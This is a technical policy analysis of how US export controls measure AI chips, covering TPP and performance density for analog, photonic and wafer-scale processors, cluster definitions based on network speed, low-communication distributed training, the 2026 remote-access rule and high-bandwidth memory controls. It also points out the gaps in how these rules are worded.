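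This definition suits a GPU, which keeps most of its memory outside the logic die, better than it suits a chip with large amounts of memory among its arithmetic units. That memory takes up logic-die area, so it lowers the density, even though it can make the chip run a language model faster. Moving the same memory to a separate memory die would raise the density without adding any arithmetic capacity.

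A chip without non-planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero, and the performance density formula divides by that area. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 technical notes address this case. For example, an analog chip with a total processing performance of 2,000 and only planar transistors would have a performance density of 2,000 / 0, which is undefined. An exporter could argue that an undefined number is not "5.92 or more", so the chip is outside both groups. An official could answer that the ratio grows without limit as the area shrinks, so the density should count as very high.

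The official's reading has odd consequences. If the same analog chip had a 20-square-millimetre digital controller made with non-planar transistors, its density would be 100, five times the H100's. If the controller shrank to 1 square millimetre, the density would be 2,000. A tiny digital part would put the chip in the stricter group, while an older controller with planar transistors might put it outside the entry, even though the analog circuits do the same work in both cases.

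The exporter's reading fits the wording better, and it also fits the test's apparent purpose of identifying dense arithmetic on advanced manufacturing processes. BIS probably had little reason to consider the case in 2023, because it would be hard to reach a score of 1,600 with an ordinary digital chip that uses planar transistors. A chip scoring 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its density, so the gap affects only scores between 1,600 and 4,800. BIS could close it by stating which test applies when the counted area is zero.

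### Scores for other kinds of chip

Published figures allow at least a rough score for several non-GPU chips. The table includes digital chips from Groq and Cerebras, an IBM research chip that computes in analog memory, the photonic processor that S. R. Ahmed and colleagues built, and Taalas's HC1, which has fixed weights.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Performance density |
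|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| Groq, first chip | 750 | 8 | 6,000 | 8.3 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | About 15,800, dense | 16 | About 253,000 | 5.5 |
| IBM analog chip | 63.1 | 8 | 505 | 3.5 |
| Photonic processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 | Depends on the control chips |
| Taalas HC1 | At least 272 | 8 (assumed) | At least 2,176 | At least 2.7 |

Groq's first chip keeps all its working memory on the die, so it doesn't need stacked memory. Otherwise it is an ordinary digital chip for multiplying matrices, and every term in the formula applies to it. Groq rates it at 188 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 3,008, and at 750 trillion at 8 bits, which gives 6,000. Unlike the H100, it is four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Its treatment therefore depends on the instruction to use the highest TPP. On the 16-bit score alone, with 725 square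 millimetres of die, it would fall into the lighter group.

When Groq announced the design in 2019, it claimed a quadrillion operations per second at a faster clock speed, which would give a score of 8,000 at 8 bits. The rule uses the highest value the manufacturer claims, so that old figure could arguably set the score, but the chip is in the stricter group either way.

TPP doesn't account for the Groq chip's main strength, memory bandwidth, or its main weakness, memory capacity. Its on-chip memory delivers about 80 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100's stacked memory, so the chip can answer a single user very quickly. But it holds only 230 megabytes. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits fits on one H100, but its weights alone need 35 Groq chips, which have a combined TPP of 210,000. Judged by TPP, the Groq system would seem 13 times as capable as the H100, but much of its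 rated arithmetic comes from chips the operator needed for their memory.

Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single chip the size of a dinner plate, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give the chip a score of 2 million, but the advertised rate appears to include sparsity. Each of the chip's 900,000 cores can perform eight 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock tick, at about 1.1 billion ticks per second. That comes to about 15,800 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Under the rule's dense-matrix clause, the score is then about 253,000, equal to that of 16 H100s.

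That comparison is reasonable for arithmetic. The wafer may do better in practice because its cores exchange data across the silicon instead of over cables between separate chips. Its lead in single-user speed comes mainly from its 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which TPP does not count.

That memory is also part of the reason for the wafer's low density. The wafer is made with the same generation of manufacturing technology as the H100, but its density is 5.5, compared with 19.4 for the H100. Density makes no legal difference for a chip with such a high TPP, but it would for a smaller one. The wafer consists of 84 identical regions of about 550 square millimetres each. As a separate chip, one region would have a TPP of about 3,000 and fall into the lighter group, because its density is just under 5.92. A GPU with the same TPP and half the area would fall into the stricter group.

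IBM's analog in-memory research chip has 64 grids of 256 by 256 devices and a maximum rate of 63.1 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Its total processing performance is 505, far below every threshold. A slower, more accurate way of reading the grids gives 16.1 trillion operations per second and a score of 129, but BIS bases the score on the theoretical maximum.

Engineers can calculate the chip's multiply-accumulate rate from the number of devices in each grid and the number of passes per second. The bit length is less clear, because the numbers entering the converters have 8 bits, but the chip multiplies an electrical signal by a weight stored as a conductance. Under the longer-number rule, an official can in practice use the bit length of the digital input and ignore the weight, but this doesn't show how accurately the chip multiplies.

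TPP also doesn't account for the chip's small capacity. Its grids hold about 4.2 million weights, so a model with 8 billion weights would need around 1,900 chips, with a combined TPP of about 960,000. That equals the TPP of 61 H100s, although the model fits on one. TPP doesn't measure energy efficiency either, where the chip does better than the H100. Based on IBM's figures, it performs about 9.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 2.8 trillion for an H100 at its 700-watt rating.

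Mythic, an American company, sells an analog chip that has the zero-area problem. The chip performs up to 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 200. It is made on a 40-nanometre process with planar transistors, so its area counts as zero and its performance density is 200 / 0. This doesn't matter for a chip with such a low total processing performance, but it would for a much larger chip of the same type.

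Some analog circuits don't perform multiply-accumulates at all. The equation solver that Ulmann and colleagues describe settles into an answer, so it has no rate of computing D = A × B + C to enter in the formula. The figure of 1.4 million operations for 128 equations describes the digital method the solver replaces. An engineer could divide that number by the settling time and quote an equivalent rate, but the chip wouldn't be performing those operations.

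**Photonic processors.** Ahmed and colleagues report a rate of 65.5 trillion operations per second for a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share an exponent, which gives a score of 1,048. If an official counted only the 8 most significant bits, the score would be 524. Light has no bit length, so the score depends on how the designers describe the number format around the optics.

The density calculation would leave out the area of the photonic cores, the most important part of the device, unless their makers used non-planar transistors in them. It would count the area of the 12-nanometre control chips. If those chips covered 500 square millimetres, the density would be 2.1, whatever area the photonic cores covered. Doubling the optical hardware and the TPP while keeping the same control chips would therefore make the processor appear twice as dense.

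Entry 3A090 may not cover a purely optical processor. It applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". Elsewhere, the control list includes optical circuits among its examples of integrated circuits, so a photonic chip can count as one, but it must also have a digital processing unit for the entry to apply.

Nearly every analog or photonic processor today contains some digital logic for control, which probably satisfies the requirement for a digital processing unit in the entry's opening words. TPP is then the total over "all processing units", without the word "digital". On a literal reading, one small digital processor brings the circuit into the entry, and the analog or optical arithmetic counts toward its score. Someone could also argue that "all processing units" means only the digital units mentioned in the opening words, in which case only the control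 logic counts. The entry lists in-memory processors among its examples, but this doesn't show which reading is right because some of those compute digitally.

The optical device that Wang and colleagues used to train a language model falls outside the rule because it is an assembly of laser, mirrors, scattering material and camera, not an integrated circuit. If it were scored anyway, multiplying its rated 1,500 trillion operations per second by the 2 bits needed for its three-valued inputs would give a TPP of 3,000. The scattering material's fixed matrix has no stated bit length and could change that number.

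**Fixed weights.** Taalas gives the HC1's speed in tokens per second, so an exporter has to calculate the operations per second. At 17,000 tokens per second and 8 billion weights, the chip performs about 136 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 272 trillion operations. The weights have only 3 or 6 bits, so the bit length depends on the values passing between layers. If those values have 8 bits, the chip would score 2,176 with a density of 2.7 and fall outside both groups. At 16 bits, it would score 4,352 with a density of 5.3 and fall in the lighter group.

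These are minimum figures because they come from the speed for one user, while the rule uses the theoretical peak. If the chip can process different users' tokens in different layers at the same time, its peak could be many times higher. The designer could calculate this peak from the circuit even though the weights are fixed. Wiring that selects a ready-made multiple still seems to count as performing a multiplication, since the result is the same and ordinary multipliers use shortcuts too.

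TPP doesn't distinguish between training a model and running one. BIS explained in 2023 that it was expanding the chip controls to cover chips useful for training advanced AI. A fixed-weight chip can't train its base model, however high its TPP, but it can run the finished model for users very quickly. That matters if the concern is how much AI an adversary can run.

TPP can greatly overstate how much useful arithmetic a chip does, as it would for Extropic's planned Z1 sampling chip. The Z1 has 269,000 pbits, each combining 16 neighbours' values up to 50 million times per second, for at most 215 trillion weighted additions per second. The neighbours' values take 1 bit each, but TPP uses the bit length of the longer input, so if the connection strengths have 8 bits, the chip's TPP is about 3,400, more than a fifth of an H100's. Each result is a single random bit, so estimating an average to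 8-bit accuracy takes on the order of 65,000 draws.

### TPP as a unit of quantity

BIS first used TPP to classify individual chips, then to set limits on the combined performance of many chips. In the Federal Register, it described the Diffusion rule as a way to regulate the spread of advanced AI models and "large clusters" of advanced chips. For most countries outside a small group of close allies, the rule set an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Separate quotas applied to some approved companies, and an exception allowed small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year. BIS never enforced these limits and has since removed them.

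A quota in TPP has a clear advantage over one that counts chips, because it allows fewer chips as they become more powerful. The allocation of 790 million TPP would have covered 50,000 H100s but only about 13,000 B300s. A limit of 50,000 chips would have allowed nearly four times as much TPP once customers moved to the B300.

The adjustment is imperfect because the B300's score comes from its 4-bit mode. The November limit on remote access, 12,000,000 TPP, equals 758 H100s or 200 B300s. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 200 B300s have a combined peak of about 1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the 758 H100s about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. A customer who can't use 4-bit arithmetic therefore gets a third less computing power from the B300s, even though both systems count equally toward the limit.

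Designs differ much more in memory than in arithmetic. The table shows roughly what 12,000,000 TPP would amount to for four of the chips, using dense scores and counting only the memory on the chip or stacked beside it.

| Chip | Number | Total memory | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 61 terabytes | 2,500 terabytes per second |
| Nvidia H200 | 758 | 107 terabytes | 3,600 terabytes per second |
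| Groq, first chip | 2,000 | 0.46 terabytes | 160,000 terabytes per second |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 47 | 2.1 terabytes | 990,000 terabytes per second |

The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has more and faster memory. The Groq system has 63 times the H100 system's bandwidth and less than a hundredth of its memory. The Groq system couldn't hold a model with a trillion weights even at 4 bits each, while the H100 system could hold many copies. Summing TPP counts all four as the same amount of computing power.

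The limit applies to a data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked when a network lets them operate as one system, with pooled resources, work spread between them and copies of the same data. The score is easy to total across such sites if each chip has one. An operator with analog or sampling hardware would have to choose a score first, and for the Z1 the total could change eightfold depending on whether the bit length is taken as 1 or 8.

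Converting a TPP total into training operations also requires a bit length. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a system of that size would need about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's training threshold. At 8 bits and the same utilisation, it would need half as long. An official therefore can't compare the American limit with the European one without knowing how the customer will use the chips.

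Besides its ceilings on chip performance, the January 2026 rule for China limits total TPP to a share of US shipments instead of a fixed amount. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of the total for that product shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, a total of 6.3 billion TPP, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau under this condition.

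When both totals refer to the same product, the score per chip cancels out, so BIS could have counted chips instead. The cap would therefore work for an analog or photonic processor even if nobody could agree on its bit length. A product with no American sales would have a cap of zero, whatever its score. The Diffusion rule's country allocations, by contrast, added different products together, so they depended on every score being comparable.

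## Interconnect speed and the definition of a computing cluster

Ten thousand chips in one building have the same total TPP as ten thousand scattered across a country, but until recently only the chips in one building could train a large model. In conventional training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, and a slow connection leaves them idle. To identify machines that could train AI, officials therefore added conditions on network speed, location and physical volume.

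### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order, which President Trump later revoked, made companies report any large computing cluster they owned or were building, along with its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained a model on it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets three conditions: the machines must be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", they must be "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and the cluster must have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

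"Transitively" means that two machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C are in the same cluster. Without this word, almost nothing would qualify as a cluster, because machines in a data centre normally connect through switches.

The transitive test depends on the speed of each link but not on the number of links. Suppose a data centre has two halls with 60,000 H100s each, fast networks inside the halls, and a single 400 Gbit/s cable between them. All 120,000 chips count as one cluster. But if they trained a model with 150 billion weights, the halls would have to send each other about 300 gigabytes of corrections after every step, which takes 6 seconds over that cable. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would finish the arithmetic for a step of 16 million tokens in 0.3 seconds, so they would be idle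 about 95 percent of the time.

If 60,000 cables of 100 Gbit/s each replaced the single 400 Gbit/s cable between the two halls, they would carry 15,000 times as much data. But no cable would be *over* 100 Gbit/s, so on a literal reading of the definition the halls would be separate clusters, and neither would reach 10²⁰ operations per second at the chips' dense 16-bit rate. Engineers avoid this problem by measuring bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links between two halves of a system.

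The wording also leaves open whether the speed is per link or per machine. A standard H100 machine has eight GPUs and eight 400 Gbit/s network connections, so it qualifies either way. A machine with eight 25 Gbit/s connections would qualify only if officials added the speeds together.

### What BIS proposed to change

BIS's now-dormant 2024 reporting proposal in the Federal Register dropped the co-location condition, excluded sparsity and raised the network speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s. Network equipment comes in speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so this moved the boundary up by one generation. Clusters of A100s, which commonly used 200 Gbit/s links, met the order's speed condition but would not have met the proposal's. Typical H100 clusters met both.

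Dropping co-location mattered because leading developers were starting to train models across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in more than one data centre. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated fibre network that connects its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can work on the same training job. The executive order would have assessed each site separately, however fast the connection between them. The proposal could have treated them as one cluster, but its wording is unclear. The proposed regulation still refers to "data center networking", while BIS's explanation refers only to "networking", so a company could argue that a cable between two states falls outside the regulation's wording.

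The co-location condition also narrowed a reporting rule for model training. The order told the Commerce Department to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs. Until the department set its own criteria, a run counted only if it both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster that met the definition. A run split between two cities would have fallen outside those interim criteria, whatever the size of the model.

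### How many chips make a cluster

Neither the order nor the proposal specifies the bit length, so the number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on which peak rate a company uses.

| Rate used | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 51,000 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | No 4-bit mode | 6,700 |

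The proposal would have excluded the sparse row and kept the others. "Theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format the chip supports, while "for training AI" suggests excluding formats that nobody trains in. That argument for excluding 4-bit rates weakened when Nvidia's researchers trained a model mostly in 4-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises separate 4-bit rates for its newer Rubin chip, 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. At the training rate, about 2,900 Rubin chips would make a reportable cluster.

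The precision at which operations are counted affects which clusters meet the definition. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster rated at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second takes 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for models. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could produce a reportable model in about a month. But if a company reaches 10²⁰ by counting 6,700 B300s at 4 bits and then trains at 16 bits, the same model takes about 174 days.

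### Supercomputers and cubic feet

The export regulations define a supercomputer by its computing capacity and physical volume instead of its network speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* requires a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. This definition is in force, and exporters need a licence for many items if they know the items will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

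A rack 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high takes up 104 cubic feet, so the limit equals 400 such racks side by side. The limit is based on the assumption that processors have to be close together to work as one machine. BIS presumably wanted to separate supercomputers from ordinary data centres, whose processors might add up to the same total across a much larger space.

AI hardware is now so dense that the volume limit excludes very little. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second in either single or double precision, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 double-precision petaflops. With four eight-GPU machines to a rack, they fill 47 racks. If a data centre is larger than the volume limit, any dense part of it that fits within the limit can still qualify.

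The definition's precision criteria are more outdated than its volume criterion. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, but AI models don't, and Nvidia has removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300. That chip performs only about 1.3 trillion double-precision operations per second, so it would take 77,000 B300s to reach 100 petaflops. The single-precision test still works for the B300, since about 2,500 of them reach 200 petaflops and fit in 35 racks of 72. A chip that handles only short numbers, such as IBM's analog research chip, has no rate in either precision, so no number of them would count as a supercomputer under this definition.

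### The limit on chip-to-chip links

BIS has also tried controlling interconnect at the level of the chip, which it had earlier been reluctant to do. When officials designed a new formula for rating computers, they considered including memory or interconnect bandwidth but found that the alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

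The first version of entry 3A090, which BIS issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it met a performance threshold and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. This total included traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to working memory. It equals 4,800 Gbit/s, the unit used in the executive order.

Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 GB/s over NVLink, the company's own chip-to-chip connection, and its H100 at 900 GB/s. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had NVLink cut to 400 GB/s but the same 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic rates as the original chips. A standard connection to the rest of the machine added 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, for totals of 464 and 528 GB/s, both under the limit.

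Slower links make training harder, but engineers can recover much of the lost performance. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication, scheduled transfers to overlap with arithmetic, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines so that less data crossed the network. The utilisation calculated earlier, about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, would be ordinary even with unrestricted links.

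The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the 600 GB/s limit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). The A800 and H800 then fell under the chip controls because of their computing performance alone. The limit had been clear enough to calculate and easy to check from a data sheet, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both the interconnect and performance thresholds. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the requirement by lowering interconnect speed while keeping the computing performance that mattered more to customers.

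### Training with little communication

The tests of network speed and location are both based on the assumption that distant or slowly connected chips can't usefully train one model. Researchers have been weakening that assumption since 2023, when a Google DeepMind team published a method called DiLoCo.

In DiLoCo, several groups of chips start with identical copies of a model. Each group trains its copy separately for many steps on different text, then calculates how far each weight has moved. The groups average these changes, apply the average to the original weights and start again. For example, if a weight starts at 0.50 and one group moves it to 0.56 while another moves it to 0.52, the average change is 0.04 and both continue from 0.54. The real method also adds some momentum from earlier rounds. The groups communicate once per round instead of once per step.

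Prime Intellect, an American company, used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The sites were on three continents, connected at roughly 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. They exchanged their weight changes every 100 steps and sent each change as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one. Together, these two measures cut the traffic by a factor of 400.

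A round of computation took about 38 minutes. When all the sites were in the United States, the exchange that followed took a median of 103 seconds, and the chips were computing 96 percent of the time. With sites on several continents, the exchange took 469 seconds, and the share of time spent computing fell to 83 percent.

Later work has gone further, in several directions:

- Google researchers reported in January 2025 that sending part of the model at a time, while computation continued, reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 with similar quality. A second Google team found that March that DiLoCo's results improved predictably with size, in tests on models of up to 10 billion weights.
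- Google DeepMind described a run in April 2026 that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.
- Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was the largest run of its kind in both model size and computation, according to its developers. Volunteers trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each site sent only the largest few percent of its changes, in very short numbers, and spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

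Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about a two-hundredth of the American model threshold. It scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a common test of knowledge, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data probably explains some of the improvement. The percentages above measure only how busy the chips were. If a model learns less from each token in a split run, splitting the run loses more efficiency than those percentages show.

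These results don't transfer directly to the largest clusters, where each step is much faster and leaves less time to send data while the chips compute. The two groups of 60,000 H100s from the earlier example, now placed in different cities, would complete 500 steps on the 150-billion-weight model in about 150 seconds. Sending the change to every weight once, at 8 bits each, means moving 1,200 gigabits. Over a 4 Gbit/s connection this takes 300 seconds, and the chips would be idle two thirds of the time unless the developer compressed the changes further or overlapped the transfers with computing. Over 100 Gbit/s it takes 12 seconds, and the chips would be busy 93 percent of the time.

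So a frontier developer would probably need much faster links than the volunteers used, but still no faster than the order's limit. Nobody has published a run of this kind near 10²⁶ operations, and it is uncertain how good the result would be at that size. But the definition already has a clear gap, because neither the order nor the proposal would have treated the two sites as one cluster.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, needs even less coordination. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which a site can do independently once it has a recent copy of the weights. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect released in May 2025, sending out a new 62-gigabyte copy took about 14 minutes, a rate of roughly 0.6 Gbit/s. Meanwhile, the sites kept working with slightly older weights. As developers use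 more of their training compute for reinforcement learning, network speed becomes a less reliable indicator of what a group of machines can do together.

### A wafer as a cluster

Wafer-sized processors create the opposite difficulty, because much of the communication that a GPU cluster sends over a network happens inside one piece of silicon. The Cerebras WSE-3 needs no network to do as much dense 16-bit arithmetic as 16 H100s, which require two machines and a network between them.

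A test of network speed therefore applies only to the traffic between wafers. Cerebras says its system has a total network capacity of 1.2 terabits per second, which in the previous generation came from twelve 100 Gbit/s links. If officials measure the speed of each link, machines with such ports are not connected at *over* 100 Gbit/s, so no number of them counts as a cluster. If they measure the total for each machine, the speed is 1,200 Gbit/s, and about 6,300 wafers reach 10²⁰ operations per second.

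The old chip-level limit would have worked less well. The system's connection carries 150 GB/s in each direction, or 300 GB/s in total. If the wafer itself exchanges data no faster than that, the 2022 version of entry 3A090 would not have covered it, even though its TPP is about 50 times the current main threshold.

Network speed is otherwise one of the easier quantities to apply to unusual hardware. Analog, photonic and spiking machines all send digital data over ordinary links, and an inspector can read the speed from the equipment. The order's other condition, operations per second, again raises the problems of counting operations on these machines.

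### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, sets no minimum network speed. Whether it applies depends on the category of chip, the total performance a data centre provides (an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000), whether the customer or its ultimate parent is based in a restricted country, and what the exporter knows.

The rule's TPP limit applies only to certain categories of items. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering items in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and in entry 4A090, which is for computers that contain such chips, along with some related items, software and technology. By the rough score in the previous section, 100,000 of Taalas's HC1 chips would have a combined TPP of at least 218 million, 18 times the limit, but none of them would count if the HC1 is outside entry 3A090.

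The new rule limits total performance rather than the number of chips. At 16-bit precision, the limit is less than a hundredth of the executive order's older cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. The two numbers have different purposes, since the order was meant to collect information from companies about the largest machines, while the new rule limits what particular customers can use.

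The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the bureau wants to keep those customers from computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models. That aim covers running models as well as training them, which helps explain why a test based on interconnect speed would fit badly. An operator can serve a model to many users by putting separate copies on separate groups of chips, and these groups hardly need to communicate with each other.

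Connections still matter when the rule adds up computing power across data centres, which count as linked if they operate as one system. The rule sets no minimum bandwidth for a link. The test could cover low-communication training, because the sites divide one job and repeatedly copy the same weights. An operator might argue that sites exchanging data once every half hour are not one system, and it would help if BIS settled this before finalising the rule.

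The rule also exempts some uses of the same hardware. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies as examples. Under this control, a data centre would therefore not need a licence to provide a Chinese retailer with 1,000 H100s for recommending products, but it would need one if the retailer used them to train a language model.

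BIS still formally controls the chips, not their rental. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. The licence covers exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips. A data centre that later begins serving covered customers also needs one, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. BIS decides applications case by case. Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

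Measuring what a customer receives will be harder than rating the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for its own use clearly receives 12.7 million TPP. If it instead sends questions to a model that runs on 10,000 shared H100s, it might use 8 percent of their time on average and all of them for a few seconds. Its average is still about 12.7 million TPP, but its peak is 158 million. TPP is a rate, so neither figure shows whether the customer had access for an hour or a year.

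## Memory controls and the separate memory stack

TPP does not account for memory. In December 2024, BIS partly addressed this by controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product. The control relies on the way companies build GPUs, in which a memory maker produces the stacks, a foundry produces the processor, and a packaging plant joins them. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, attribute 97 percent of world production to three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. BIS therefore has only a few suppliers to watch and a stage at which the memory crosses borders separately, but several other designs have no such stage.

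### Why bandwidth limits AI chips

A chip that keeps a dense model's weights in outside memory has to read them all for every token, so for a single user

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}$$

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits fills 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which allows at most 69 tokens per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H200's peak 8-bit arithmetic rate would be enough for 14,100 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units would therefore be busy about half a percent of the time.

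When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the weights once per step for all of them, but it must also read the stored keys and values of each conversation. In Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama models, these take 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. With 32 such conversations, the H200 reads 112 gigabytes per step instead of the 70 needed for the weights alone. It completes 43 steps per second and writes about 1,370 tokens per second across all the conversations, using roughly a tenth of its peak arithmetic. Its output would nearly double with twice the bandwidth but would hardly change with twice the TPP.

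When a model reads a prompt, a step engineers call prefill, the chip has all the prompt's tokens at the start and can use each weight on thousands of them at once, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. Bandwidth matters most in decoding, when the model writes its answer one token after another.

### The December 2024 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as entry 3A090.c. The entry, which is in force, requires a licence to send HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The control also covers memory that companies make abroad with American technology, including memory from the Korean suppliers.

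$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth of the stack or package (GB/s)}}{\text{its area (mm}^2)}$$

The industry standard for HBM4, the newest generation, gives each stack 2,048 data lines, each carrying 8 gigabits per second, according to All About Circuits. That is 16,384 gigabits, or 2,048 gigabytes, per second. Manufacturers don't always publish a stack's area, but The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* assumes between 100 and 125 square millimetres for earlier stacks. If an HBM4 stack covers 125 square millimetres, its bandwidth density is 16.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, about eight times the threshold.

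The table repeats the calculation for other memory. The HBM3E figure and the faster HBM4 figure come from Micron. The last two rows cover ordinary memory packages and use typical sizes.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 100–125 | 2.5–3.1 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 100–125 | 3.7–4.6 |
| HBM3E, Micron | Over 1,200 | 100–125 | 9.6–12 |
| HBM4, industry standard | 2,048 | 100–125 | 16–20 |
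| HBM4, Micron | Over 2,800 | 100–125 | 22–28 |
| GDDR7 (graphics cards) | 128 | About 170 | 0.75 |
| LPDDR5X (phones and laptops) | 68 | About 170 | 0.4 |

BIS set the threshold for bandwidth density, or bandwidth per unit of area, in a wide gap between HBM and other memory, so a modest error in the area doesn't change whether a product is covered. It chose density over total bandwidth so that the control would still apply if a designer used more, smaller stacks. Memory doesn't have to follow the industry's HBM standard to be covered, which matters for Huawei's custom designs.

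The licence requirement starts at a density of 2, but an exception covers HBM below 3.3, which by these estimates means HBM2, a generation from 2016. The exception is narrow, though The Next Platform treats 3.3 as the general limit for exports to China. The exception lets US and allied companies use packaging plants in restricted countries. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, distributors can't take part, and the finished chip normally has to stay below the limits on TPP and performance density. If the plant doesn't belong to a US or allied company, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them and has to investigate any discrepancy above 1 percent.

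BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, the type of memory inside an HBM stack. The definition determines which factories face equipment restrictions. The old test used the spacing of features on the chip, and manufacturers could stay within it while packing in more memory through compact cells or stacking. The December rule instead counted DRAM as advanced if its cell area was below 0.0019 square micrometres or its density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later, Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) widened those limits to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added a count of vertical connections. The analysis firm TechInsights measured an ordinary memory chip from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, at about 0.0020 square micrometres per cell and 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, which is just outside both December limits but within both January limits.

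### The H20

The HBM entry excludes packages that contain both HBM and logic if their "dominant function" is processing. The simple interface chip at the base of a memory stack doesn't count as a processor for this purpose. BIS classifies the excluded packages by TPP and performance density instead, reasoning that the controls on the finished chip were sufficient. Grunewald and Akula describe the exclusion as a gap that some companies reportedly exploited in late 2024 and early 2025, and cite an assessment that this trade has since stopped.

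Nvidia's H20 exposed a more basic problem with BIS's reasoning. Nvidia designed the chip for China after the 2023 rules, with 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a die as large as the H100's. Its TPP of 2,368 and performance density of 2.9 put it just outside both groups of controlled processors. But its six HBM stacks hold 96 gigabytes and deliver 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. With the 70-billion-weight model, an H20 can generate up to 57 tokens per second for one user, compared with up to 48 for an H100. The H20 is thus 19 percent faster at this task, despite having only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Every H20 also took six stacks into China that would have needed a licence if Samsung or SK Hynix had shipped them separately.

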